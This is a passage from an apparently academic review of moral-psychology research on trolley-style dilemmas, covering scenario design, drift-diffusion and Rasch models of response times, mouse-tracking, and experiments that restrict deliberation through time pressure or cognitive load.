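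The ratio of lives saved to lives lost can also change the result of an experiment on deliberation. Quinlan and Cohen report that Trémolière and Bonnefon asked people to judge dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots. Participants approved of sacrificing one person to save five less often when the pattern was complicated than when it was simple, but the pattern made no such difference when the sacrifice would save 500.

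Some respondents may also doubt the premise of Footbridge, that one man's body will stop a trolley. Let *p* be the probability that it does. Pushing him leads on average to 1 + 5(1 − *p*) deaths and standing still leads to 5, so pushing saves lives on average only if *p* is above 0.2. Someone who privately puts the chance at 10% and wants as few deaths as possible should refuse to push, and the researcher will record a deontological response. Switch is much easier to believe, since everyone knows that railway switches divert trains. Part of the difference between responses to the two cases could therefore come from doubts about whether the man would stop the trolley. Researchers can check this by asking respondents what they think would have happened.

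Wording and presentation also affect the results. In Klenk's review, answers shifted by 0.36 depending on whether researchers asked people what they would do or what they found acceptable. The order of the scenarios had an effect of 0.45, as people who read Footbridge first often then reject flipping the switch too. A scenario's length is a particular problem when measuring response times, because people need more time to read a longer story and keep track of more characters.

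### How large the effects are

The ranking of factors in Klenk's review is rough. The two largest estimates, 2.12 for a factor called intuitiveness and 1.79 for serotonin level, came from single studies of 16 and 24 people, too few for either number to mean much. The estimate of 1.27 for physical force has better support, but it's hard to reconcile with the review's estimate of only 0.40 for the whole difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, since physical force is just one of the things that distinguish them. *Many Labs 2* found a gap of 1.35 between Switch and Footbridge alone.

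The estimates are probably too high, because Klenk included only peer-reviewed articles and found statistical signs of publication bias. Of the 53 articles, 37 found effects in personal dilemmas only, while the other 16 reported an effect across personal and impersonal dilemmas together.

Even so, Klenk's estimates for cognitive load and time pressure, which limit deliberation, were 0.34 and 0.35, about half as large as those for the victim's prospects or a benefit to the agent. If two experiments on deliberation use different dilemmas and get different answers, the choice of dilemmas is an obvious possible explanation.

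Physical force is the scenario feature with the strongest evidence, because Bago and colleagues found its effect in every region of their 45-country replication. They varied whether the agent's own muscles moved the victim and whether the agent intended the harm as a means of saving the others. In Western samples, force mattered more when the agent used the victim as a means. The evidence for this interaction was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern samples, where it depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Participants' individualism or collectivism was not strongly associated with their answers.

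These results are a further problem for the 2001 sorting rule, which includes neither physical force nor intention. Under that rule, dropping a man through a trapdoor counts as personal, just like pushing him, because it harms a particular person without deflecting a threat onto him. Both versions of the first pair in the table therefore fall into the same category. Because force and intention interact, a researcher who balances them separately may still draw the wrong conclusion. Testing all four combinations of force or no force with means or side effect is safer.

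### Imagined and real choices

All of this evidence comes from people answering questions about imaginary deaths. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared such answers with a choice that seemed to have real consequences. Participants saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The researchers told them that the five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Another group read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

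According to Quinlan and Cohen, 34% of the people who only read about the mice chose to leave the shock on the five, compared with 16% of those who faced the cages. That is an odds ratio of about 2.7, or a standardized mean difference of about 0.55. So people were more willing to sacrifice the one mouse in the real situation than in the hypothetical one. Participants had also filled in questionnaires, some meant to measure their tendency to give utilitarian responses to hypothetical dilemmas, but their scores did not predict who pressed the button.

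The experiment shows that hypothetical answers can be a poor guide to behaviour even when the two situations match closely. It is weaker evidence about Footbridge, because pressing a button to divert a shock resembles Switch, the victims were mice, and the shock was not meant to kill them. People who readily divert a shock might still refuse to push a man off a bridge, whether the situation is real or hypothetical. The failure of the questionnaires is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, since a single yes-or-no choice is an unreliable measure of anyone's general tendencies.

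The difference also doesn't show why people acted as they did. Quinlan and Cohen suggest that the real setting may have made people more willing to choose one option without changing how they reasoned. The countdown could have contributed, because it made doing nothing feel like a decision.

### What good materials need

Each scenario should set a serious harm against a clear benefit, so that a fair number of people choose each option. To study one feature, such as physical force, researchers need many pairs of scenarios that differ in that feature but match in length, stakes and wording. Their analysis should treat the scenarios as a sample, and they should ask respondents whether they believed the story. They should also publish the full text of their scenarios, which many have not done. Klenk could not always establish which dilemmas an experiment had used.

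The psychologists Moore, Clark and Kane came close to this standard in 2008. They wrote 24 scenarios, each with one ending in which the agent harms the victim directly and another in which the harm is less direct. The two endings differ in length by at most two words. The scenarios also vary in whether the agent benefits and whether the victim would die anyway. Some pairs still differ in more than one way. In one, the agent either throws a child out of a rowing boat or rows away from a child in the water, so the endings also differ in whether the agent kills the child or lets the child die.

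Nobody seems to have counted how many published experiments meet all of these requirements. The closest figure covers only the most basic one, that a dilemma should contain the right kind of conflict. Quinlan and Cohen describe a check in which five professional philosophers read the scenarios from the 2007 study of ventromedial patients, most of which came from Greene's set. The philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones. This problem affects the 2007 study's main result less, because that result came from 13 high-conflict scenarios rather than the whole set. But many later researchers took their dilemmas from the same source, and a result averaged over the full set may depend heavily on scenarios that lacked the intended conflict.

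## What response times can show about moral processing

In some studies, people take longer on average to give utilitarian responses than deontological ones. Researchers have often concluded that the utilitarian responses come from deliberation, because deliberation is slow. Response times from the 2001 study seemed to support this until McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them. But the inference would be unreliable even if every scenario in the study had been a real dilemma.

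Inferring intuition or deliberation from response times is a reverse inference, like inferring emotion from an active brain region. One way it can fail is that people decide slowly when they like two options about equally, which is the focus of *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015).

### Why closely balanced choices take longer

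Krajbich and colleagues imagine experimenters testing whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. Participants make a series of choices, each between one ale and one bourbon. If an experimenter happens to stock excellent ales and cheap bourbons, most people will choose the ale quickly. They will choose the bourbon mainly when the two drinks are closely matched, which makes the decision slower, so ale will look like the intuitive choice. An experimenter with cheap ales and excellent bourbons will find the opposite in the same population.

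The same thing happened when 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous recipient. The selfish division gave the chooser more, and the generous one gave the recipient more. Participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, taking 2.8 seconds on average for selfish choices and 3.1 for generous ones. The more often someone chose selfishly, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones. For people who chose each option about half the time, the gap was close to zero. Krajbich and colleagues then estimated how strongly each person preferred one division to the other on each trial. Once they took this into account, selfish and generous choices took about the same time, so the original gap doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive.

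They also showed that a researcher could create a gap in response times by selecting the questions. In another dataset, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. Overall, people chose the two options about equally often and at similar speeds. The team then kept only 140 of the choices, selected so that the immediate payment was usually more attractive. In this subset, people chose the immediate payment significantly faster than the later one, although none of their answers had changed. In a public goods game, the team reversed the relationship between speed and generosity by changing the payoffs.

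None of these choices involved killing anyone, but the argument applies directly to sacrificial dilemmas. Most people reject the push in Footbridge, and presumably many of them find the decision easy. Those who approve are more likely to find it close.

### One process that produces two speeds

The drift-diffusion model makes this argument exact. It describes a choice as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. In a moral dilemma, the running total starts at 0. Considerations in favour of the sacrifice push it up and considerations against push it down. The person gives a utilitarian response if the total reaches an upper threshold at +*a*, and a deontological response if it reaches a lower threshold at −*a*. The drift *v* is the average rate at which the total moves, and *s* is the amount of random noise. Two formulas follow:

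- probability of a utilitarian response = 1/(1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))
- mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, nearly equals its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. As the drift approaches zero, the mean time therefore approaches *a*²/*s*², its maximum for given thresholds and noise. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives more general formulas for people who start closer to one threshold than the other.

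Suppose that *a* and *s* both equal 1, and that 1,000 people judge each of two dilemmas. Item A has a drift of −2, so the evidence points strongly against the sacrifice. Item B has a drift of 0, so the considerations are evenly balanced. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Item | Drift | Utilitarian responses | Their mean time | Deontological responses | Their mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
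| A | −2 | 18 | 0.48 | 982 | 0.48 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 1.00 | 500 | 1.00 |
| **Both** | | **518** | **0.98** | **1,482** | **0.66** |

Within each item, the two responses take equally long. This is always true when the drift is constant and the starting point is midway between the thresholds, as *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) also describes. In the pooled data, however, utilitarian responses take about 50% longer than deontological ones, because nearly all of them come from the slow item, while about two thirds of the deontological responses come from the fast one. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that people had to deliberate to reach a utilitarian response, although everyone in the example used the same process for both.

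Excluding dilemmas that almost everyone rejects would reduce the problem but not remove it. If item A had a drift of −1, 12% of people would approve of the sacrifice, enough to pass the 5% cut-off in the reanalysis of the 2001 data. The pooled average response times would still be 0.95 for utilitarian responses and 0.85 for deontological ones.

Mixing people has the same effect as mixing items. The two rows could also describe a person who strongly opposes sacrifices and a person who is torn about them. If the first person were instead strongly in favour, with a drift of +2, the utilitarian responses would be the faster ones. People tend to be quick when they give their usual answer and slow when a difficult case leads them to give the other. This could explain a pattern that puzzled Greene in his 2008 data, where people who often gave utilitarian responses gave them faster than deontological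 ones.

### Choices that could go either way

A fairer test compares the two responses when a person is equally likely to give either. Researchers can't measure that likelihood directly, because they usually ask each person about a dilemma only once. They can estimate it with a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. The model assigns each person an ability *A* and each question a difficulty *D*, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(*A* − *D*))). For moral dilemmas, researchers arbitrarily count the utilitarian response as correct. "Ability" then means a tendency to approve of sacrifices, and "difficulty" means how strongly a dilemma discourages approval.

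This is the drift-diffusion model's formula with *A* − *D* in place of 2*av*/*s*². When a person's ability equals a dilemma's difficulty, the drift is zero and each response has a 50% probability.

*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) introduced this test and applied it to five datasets. In 2017, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay extended it in a meta-analysis of 26 experiments. Many used gruesome sacrifices like those in Greene's studies. Others used more realistic cases, such as setting small fires in a redwood forest to prevent a large one, or asked whether to break a rule, for example by lying under oath to save an innocent person from conviction. None of the data had been collected to test this question, so researchers had little reason to publish only results that favoured one side.

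The corrective model predicts that utilitarian responses will be slower even at the 50% point, because some people who give them must first override an intuitive response. Baron and Gürçay argued that the same prediction follows if both processes start together but intuition gains strength sooner. If the two responses instead compete equally from the start, they should take equally long at that point.

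They took equally long on average. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gap of more than about 4% in either direction. Results varied between experiments more than chance would explain, but not after Baron and Gürçay removed one outlier. One of the five datasets from 2012 had shown the gap that the corrective model predicts, but it was unusual among the 26, and some of the others showed the reverse.

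Utilitarian responses were still slightly slower overall. Baron and Gürçay traced this to differences between people. Those who approved of more sacrifices took longer to answer, whichever answer they gave. Perhaps reflective people are both slower and more utilitarian. But a difference between people doesn't show that any of them would have answered differently with less time.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against a correction process that is both slow and common, but it can't exclude one that is quick or rare. If people typically take ten seconds to answer, a 4% gap is 0.4 seconds, which might be long enough to dismiss a first impulse. The gap would also be small if only a few utilitarian responses involved such a correction.

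### Mouse movements and changes of mind

Researchers use mouse-tracking to look for the override itself. If people who approve of the push are first inclined to refuse, they might start moving the cursor towards "no" before turning towards "yes". The psychologist Gregory Koop tested this in 2013. Participants read a scenario and clicked a box at the bottom of the screen, and the two options then appeared in the upper corners. The computer recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second until the participant chose an option. Koop measured how far each path bent towards the rejected option, how often it changed direction and how often it crossed the midline.

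In the first experiment, with 91 students, none of these measures differed between utilitarian and deontological responses after Koop excluded the dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the proposed action. The method could detect hesitation, since students moved less directly in dilemmas they rated as difficult. In a second experiment, with 96 students, each option described an action and its result, such as opening a submarine hatch to save most of the crew. Students changed course and crossed the midline more often before giving deontological responses, the opposite of what the corrective model predicts.

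Gürçay and Baron (2017), in *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement*, also recorded mouse movements. They found that people switched from the deontological to the utilitarian option no more often than the other way. According to Quinlan and Cohen, Gürçay and Baron concluded that both responses are typically available to people and in conflict.

Participants in Koop's experiments read about the danger and the possible sacrifice before they started to move the cursor. Some could have had an intuitive response and overridden it while reading, and their cursor movements would not have shown this. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* acknowledges that long texts are a general difficulty for the method. In two preregistered studies, *Paradigm constraints on moral decision‐making dynamics* also found that people choosing between two options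 moved the mouse differently from an early stage than people answering on a continuous scale. So the lack of visible reversals adds to the evidence from response times, but it would be weak evidence alone.

### Theories with a single process

If utilitarian and deontological responses take equally long and show no characteristic order, people may reach both in the same way. Quinlan and Cohen defend a theory of this kind, psychological value theory, which Cohen helped develop. It treats moral judgments as ordinary choices between things of different value. According to the theory, people have a somewhat variable sense of how much each option is worth, and they accumulate evidence until they can tell which is worth more. They take longer to decide when the values overlap than when they are far apart. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model explains more than 90% of the variation in choices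 and response times in experiments across several cultures.

*Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations* (Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson, 2014) takes the same general approach. In its model, support for an option accumulates depending on where the person is looking, so the visual system may influence moral choices just as it does other choices.

Psychological value theory attributes the reluctance to push in Footbridge to a bias towards inaction. This bias could take at least two forms, which predict different response times. People might start closer to the threshold for refusing, or they might hold the case for pushing to a stricter standard. Suppose that *a* and *s* are again 1, but the person starts at −0.5 and has a drift of 0.61. The head start and the drift cancel out, so the person is equally likely to push or refuse, but refusals take 0.51 on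 average and decisions to push take 1.13. Baron and Gürçay found no such gap at the 50% point, so a large head start for refusing can't be typical of the dilemmas they analysed. A stricter standard for pushing would lower the drift, which fits their result.

A single accumulation process can also draw on more than one source of evidence. The drift-diffusion model describes how considerations combine, not where they come from. An emotional response to pushing someone and a calculation of the lives saved could both add to the same total. Removing the emotional response would then make people more utilitarian, as the study of patients with ventromedial damage found. Quinlan and Cohen are right that slow utilitarian responses don't require two competing systems, but their model doesn't explain why people have the bias. Greene's current view, on which distinct processes need not differ in speed,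 could explain it.

### The same model for intuition and deliberation

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested whether one model fits both intuitive and deliberate decisions. Their 128 participants made choices about shares, not moral judgments. In each of 60 problems, participants saw four experts' predictions about two shares and how often each expert had been right in the past. They chose the share they expected to do better and rated their confidence. The researchers told some participants to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the others to reflect and take their time.

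The instructions had a clear effect. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group. The deliberate group also chose the better share, according to probability theory, more often (91% vs. 87% of the time).

Forst and Glöckner then compared several models of how people combine the experts' predictions. They favoured parallel constraint satisfaction, in which the predictions and the two shares form a network. Each prediction strengthens or weakens a share, the shares in turn affect the weight of the predictions, and the network keeps adjusting until it settles on one choice. People take longer when the evidence is mixed because the network needs more rounds to settle. In the other models, people apply rules step by step, such as following the most reliable expert who favoured one share.

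The network model best fit 59% of participants, and the two groups did not differ significantly in which models fit them best. The network model also predicted response times and confidence better in the deliberate group than in the other group. If deliberation had made people switch to step-by-step reasoning, the model should have fit them worse. Deliberation seemed to help people carry out the same process more carefully.

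The sample was small enough to miss a modest shift between strategies, and Forst and Glöckner warn that their result doesn't show that intuition and deliberation always use identical processes. Their participants also had all the evidence in front of them, and probability theory supplied a right answer. A person deliberating about Footbridge has to decide what counts as evidence, and may think of new considerations while doing so. The study therefore shows that a large difference in speed and effort need not involve a different kind of process, but it leaves open whether moral deliberation involves one.

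### Controlling for difficulty

Response times are still useful if researchers account for how close a choice was, and one use is to measure that closeness. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, point out that a single choice does not show how strongly a person prefers an option, but people often respond faster when their preference is stronger. If two people both refuse to push, the slower one was probably closer to approving, provided they read at similar speeds and were equally cautious.

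Researchers can also compare how long people take to give the same answer to different versions of a problem. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) defend this method in *Rethinking fast and slow*, a reply to Krajbich and colleagues, but accept that a slow response isn't necessarily a deliberate one. They describe experiments in which people guess someone's job. For example, Paul seems like a doctor but comes from a group in which 99.5% of people are nurses. Most participants go by the stereotype, but they take about five seconds longer to do so when most of the group has the other job than when most of the group has the stereotypical one. This suggests that many of them notice the conflict.

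A single-process model can explain this delay, because conflicting evidence makes the choice closer. Pennycook and colleagues think it is less able to explain what happened when the group was split 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5. Conflict then slowed the stereotypical answers less, but people who went by the group's composition took about as long as before. In a simple drift-diffusion model, changing the balance of evidence should affect the speed of both answers. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who went by the group's composition spent most of their time overriding the stereotype, which was equally strong in both versions. Their evidence comes from probability problems, but researchers could look for a similar pattern in moral dilemmas.

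Choices and response times together can also distinguish a cautious person from a torn one. Suppose the noise is 1 for both. Someone with thresholds at ±1 and no drift takes 1 unit of time on average and approves of half of all sacrifices. Someone with thresholds at ±1.5 and a drift of −1.46 also takes 1 unit on average, but approves of only about 1%. The second person has a clear view but requires more evidence before answering, which the average times alone would not show.

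If thinking longer only raises the thresholds, it should make people more consistent in whatever direction they already lean. With a drift of −0.5 and noise of 1, moving the thresholds from ±1 to ±2 reduces utilitarian responses from 27% to 12%. With a drift of +0.5, the same change increases them from 73% to 88%. More deliberation would then make people less willing to push in Footbridge and more willing to flip the switch in Switch, whereas Greene's original model predicts that it would make them more willing to push. To test these predictions, researchers have to change how long people think rather than compare response times from people who choose their own pace, because slower people may differ from faster ones in their drift as well as their thresholds.

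## Experiments that limit or encourage deliberation about dilemmas

Greene's original model predicts that people will give fewer utilitarian responses when researchers restrict their deliberation, at least in cases like Footbridge. Some experiments have found fewer, some have found more, and the largest one discussed here found no overall difference.

### How the treatments work and fail

In time-pressure experiments, participants must answer before a deadline, often with a countdown on the screen. The comparison group either has no deadline or has to wait before answering. The method works only if the deadline interrupts deliberation but leaves people enough time to understand the question. Setting such a deadline is hard because a dilemma can take half a minute to read. If the deadline includes reading time, slow readers may answer without understanding what each option would lead to. If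 the clock starts after the reading, people can deliberate before it starts.

Poor comprehension can produce the same effect that Greene's model predicts. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes research by Kusev and colleagues in which people made more utilitarian choices when the text included the full consequences of their actions. People who had this information and chose to save the five also decided fastest. Hurried readers who miss some of the consequences might therefore give fewer utilitarian responses even if deliberation made no difference.

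In cognitive load experiments, people judge dilemmas while doing a second task. If that task is too easy, they can still deliberate, and if it is too hard, they may ignore it or stop paying attention to the dilemma. They usually have as much time as they want, so they can also make up for the distraction by taking longer. Load may therefore slow their deliberation without preventing it.

In depletion experiments, researchers tire people before they see the dilemmas, on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, used a common version in which participants watch a silent video of an interview for seven minutes while trying not to look at words on the screen. They acknowledge that failed replications have cast doubt on the method. If depletion doesn't weaken self-control, an experiment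 that relies on it cannot test Greene's model.

The simplest treatment is to tell people to answer intuitively or to think carefully. Participants may ignore the instruction or guess what the experimenter wants. Someone told to follow their gut may infer that an emotional answer is expected, while someone told to deliberate may think they should add up lives.

Researchers can also create a false effect by excluding people who don't comply. Suppose 50 of 100 people would approve of a sacrifice with or without a deadline, but 20 people, including 15 of those 50, miss the deadline. If the researcher drops them, 35 of the remaining 80 approve, or 44%, so the deadline seems to have lowered approval by six points even though it changed nobody's verdict.

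### Greene's load experiment

In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested 82 people. The text of each dilemma appeared one character at a time, with a stream of digits scrolling beneath it. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. They expected load to make utilitarian responses slower, less common, or both.

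Cognitive load slowed utilitarian responses by about 0.75 seconds on average but had no detectable effect on the speed of deontological responses. It did not significantly change the proportion of utilitarian responses. The paper's title is accurate if "interferes with" means "slows down", but readers could easily take it to mean that load changed people's verdicts.

The slowing is compatible with Greene's model, since participants may have completed the same deliberation more slowly. But it is weaker evidence than a change in verdicts, because it depends on sorting response times by the answers people chose. If load slowed every decision in proportion to its length, it would add the most time to closely balanced decisions, and utilitarian responses may come disproportionately from those. This wouldn't explain why load added no time to deontological responses, although a sample of 82 may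 be too small to detect a small effect.

The experiment could also have missed a modest change in verdicts. Cova and colleagues' direct replication had 85 participants, so it was hardly more likely to detect one.

*Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks* (Houston, 2010), a Harvard master's thesis, reports four online experiments. Neither memorising up to nine characters nor an eight-second deadline significantly changed how often people gave utilitarian responses. The proportion of utilitarian responses rose slightly in all four, but even if the treatments had no effect, four independent results would all change in the same direction one time in eight.

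### Evidence for the predicted effect

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found that people's verdicts changed with the time available. They assigned 67 psychology students either to answer within eight seconds or to deliberate for three minutes first. They used a pilot study to choose ten dilemmas in which neither answer dominated. Three of these were "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms the victim as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat.

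In the high-conflict dilemmas, 48% of responses were utilitarian under time pressure, compared with 69% after three minutes. The other seven dilemmas showed no significant difference. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 students either to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible or to deliberate for as long as they liked. In the high-conflict dilemmas, 50% of responses were utilitarian among students told to answer quickly, compared with 68% among those told to deliberate.

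These results fit Greene's model well, since time mattered only where the emotional response should be strongest. Careless answers probably don't explain them. Hurried students gave utilitarian responses in the high-conflict dilemmas about half the time, close to what guessing would produce. But they did so 79% of the time in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect of direct action, so they can't have been guessing throughout.

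It is less clear that deliberation caused the difference. The students spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma before the question appeared and the clock started. Those under time pressure then answered in less than three seconds on average. They could have done much of their thinking while reading, although this should have made the two groups more alike.

An additional condition raises a more serious problem. Suter and Hertwig distracted 34 students for three minutes and then asked for their intuitive judgments. In high-conflict dilemmas, 69% of their responses were utilitarian, the same as among students who spent the three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought during the distraction controlled the students' first reaction. Perhaps the emotional reaction fades within three minutes, whether or not people think about the dilemma. In either case, the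 delay seems to have changed judgments without deliberation that needs working memory.

*Efficient kill-save ratios ease up the cognitive demands on counterintuitive moral utilitarianism* (Trémolière and Bonnefon, 2014) found that time pressure and having to remember a complicated dot pattern both reduced utilitarian responses when the sacrifice would save five people, but not when it would save 500. Trémolière and Bonnefon concluded that utilitarian responses can become effortless when enough people would be saved.

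Quinlan and Cohen describe a different interpretation of these experiments. Without load or time pressure, people approved of the sacrifice about equally often whether it would save five people or 500. The number mattered only to people who were distracted or hurried. Load reduced approval when five lives were at stake but not when 500 were, so some critics overstate the result when they conclude that load and time pressure made people more utilitarian. The result does suggest that people can respond to a large difference in numbers without much deliberation, which fits poorly with a model in which weighing harms and benefits depends on deliberation.

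### A large experiment with no overall effect

Tinghög and colleagues tested time pressure on 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged Switch, Footbridge and two other dilemmas. In one, a night watchman can divert deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one. In the other, someone in a sinking lifeboat can throw an injured passenger overboard. About half the participants had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

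Across the four dilemmas, 48.6% of responses were utilitarian under time pressure and 45.3% after the delay, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.10). The 95% confidence interval calculated from that *p*-value runs from about 1 percentage point lower under time pressure to 7 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this deadline did not substantially reduce utilitarian responses to these dilemmas on average.

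The effect of time pressure varied by dilemma. It increased approval of the push in Footbridge from 15% to 25%, and of flipping the switch in Switch from 59% to 66%. In the lifeboat dilemma, it reduced approval from 51% to 46%, but this difference was significant only after the team adjusted for age, gender and country. It had no significant effect in the fumes dilemma.

The Footbridge result is the most troublesome for Greene's model, which predicts that hurried people will be least utilitarian in that dilemma. Counting everyone who missed the deadline as refusing to push would only reduce approval among hurried participants from 25% to 24%. Guessing could explain the Footbridge result, but not the rise in approval in Switch. Guessing pulls approval towards 50%, so if 29% of the hurried participants had guessed, approval would have risen from 15% to 25% in Footbridge but fallen from 59%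 to 56% in Switch.

The Switch results are also evidence against the idea that more deliberation only raises the thresholds in a drift-diffusion model. If that were its only effect, people who had to wait should have leaned more strongly towards the popular answer in both cases, but they did so only in Footbridge.

The experiment's main weakness is that the two groups may have deliberated for similar lengths of time. The students in Suter and Hertwig's study took about 27 seconds to read similar dilemmas. At that speed, someone with a 35-second deadline would have about eight seconds left to think, and someone in the delay group could answer just as soon after finishing the text, although they were free to take longer. This could explain why the overall difference was small, but not why Footbridge showed a clear difference in the wrong direction.

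Tinghög and colleagues tested whether time pressure encouraged intuitive answers by offering people a choice between two bowls of jellybeans. One bowl held more coloured beans but gave a lower chance of drawing one. Under time pressure 34% chose it, compared with 18% after a delay. But they ran this test in a separate session with a seven-second deadline, so it doesn't show that the 35-second deadline for the moral dilemmas was short enough to limit deliberation.

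They also ran a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students. All the treated students watched the depleting video, and some also had to remember seven-digit numbers while they judged the dilemmas. Of the treated students' responses, 46.0% were utilitarian, compared with 50.7% in the control group. The difference wasn't significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 10 points lower to 1 point higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect in the direction Greene predicted. Among the individual dilemmas, only the fumes dilemma showed a significant difference, with 69% approval among treated students and 80% in the control group.

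Combining the two treatments makes this result hard to interpret. Students who had to ignore the words in the video rated it only slightly more tiring than other students did (3.2 vs. 2.8 on a five-point scale). Remembering long numbers clearly took effort, but about a quarter of the students who had to remember them got at least one wrong. Some of them may have given up on the numbers to concentrate on the dilemmas.

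Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, also found no effect of time pressure on choices. Participants read each scenario at their own pace, and then some had eight seconds to read the proposed action and respond. The time-pressured group answered in little more than half the time the other group took, but both groups gave utilitarian responses 22% of the time in dilemmas resembling Footbridge. The experiment used 60 dilemmas, which makes its results less dependent on particular stories, but the final sample had only 53 people, after the team excluded six for not following instructions and one for missing too many responses.

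### Evidence for the opposite effect

In *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) imposed a deadline much shorter than 35 seconds and found more utilitarian responses. The shorter deadline is a better test of intuition because it leaves less time to deliberate. But it also leaves less time to read carefully, so the result is evidence of utilitarian intuitions only if participants understood the choice.

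Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) asked the same 119 female students in Japan about Switch three times (*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*). The students answered first within five seconds, then with no time limit, and finally after discussing the case in small groups for about five minutes. Utilitarian responses fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make people less utilitarian, so they are unlikely to have deliberately steered the students towards this result.

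The design still can't isolate the effect of deliberation. Everyone answered in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times under the same conditions. Between the first two answers, the students also rated their agreement with ten statements about the dilemma. Seven gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as not wanting to be responsible for victimising one person, and three gave reasons in favour. The questionnaire may have suggested objections the students would not have thought of themselves.

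The students' ratings suggest that reluctance to take responsibility was one reason for refusing, since students who were less willing to take it were more likely to refuse at every stage. Concern for the one person's rights and dignity did not consistently predict their answers. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that "deontological" may be the wrong label for some of these refusals.

Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, examined responsibility more directly. They asked Chinese students to remember either a complicated pattern of five dots or a simple row of four while judging two versions of each dilemma. In the action version, participants decided whether to carry out the sacrifice themselves. In the omission version, someone else was about to carry it out, and participants decided whether to stop them or let it happen, which counted as the utilitarian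 response.

Remembering the complicated pattern increased utilitarian responses from 57% to 71% in the action versions. The omission versions showed no significant difference (75% with the simple pattern and 70% with the complicated one). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with enough mental capacity consider their own responsibility for the victim's death, which makes them less willing to act, and that load interrupts this thinking.

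But cognitive load may simply have made participants more willing to intervene. They answered "would" or "would not", and "would" was the utilitarian answer in the action versions but the deontological answer in the omission versions. Load increased "would" answers in both, from 57% to 71% in the action versions and from 25% to 30% in the omission versions. Zheng and colleagues relied on a test of whether load affected utilitarian responses differently in the two versions. Given their scoring, this is arithmetically the same as testing whether load made people say "would" more often.

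Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. The person facing death was a relative of the participant, such as a brother. Participants with the complicated pattern chose the sacrifice 50% of the time, compared with 34% for those with the simple pattern. The difference was similar whether they had to act or only let others act. Perhaps those with more capacity to deliberate gave more weight to family loyalty.

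In the first experiment, people remembered the complicated patterns slightly better than the simple ones (92% vs. 90%). They may have tried harder, but they had also seen the complicated patterns for a second longer, so the task may not have restricted deliberation much.

### What could explain the conflict

The table gives the percentage of utilitarian responses in each condition.

| Experiment | Restricted condition | Comparison condition | Dilemmas | Restricted | Comparison |
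|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first experiment | 8 s after reading | 3 min wait | Three high-conflict | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, second experiment | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate | Same three | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, time pressure | 35 s limit | 35 s wait | Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, time pressure | 35 s limit | 35 s wait | Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
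| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | 8 s limit | No limit | 30 like Footbridge | 22% | 22% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 5 s limit | Asked again, no limit | Switch | 53% | 44% |
| Zheng and colleagues, first experiment | Complicated pattern | Simple pattern | Four action versions | 71% | 57% |

Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Several of these experiments had fewer than 50 people in each group, so the statistically significant effects they found may well be overestimates.

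The comparison conditions also differed, and a three-minute wait may have effects that a 35-second wait does not, such as letting emotion fade. The questions varied too. Suter and Hertwig, like Tinghög and colleagues, asked whether the act was morally right, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked what participants would do. Someone imagining their own action may think more about guilt and blame.

Culture seems unlikely to fully explain why restricting deliberation sometimes makes responses more utilitarian. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute their result partly to a particular concern in Japan with avoiding a bad reputation, and the Chinese experiments also found this effect. But time pressure also made judgments of Footbridge more utilitarian in the combined Swedish, Austrian and American sample.

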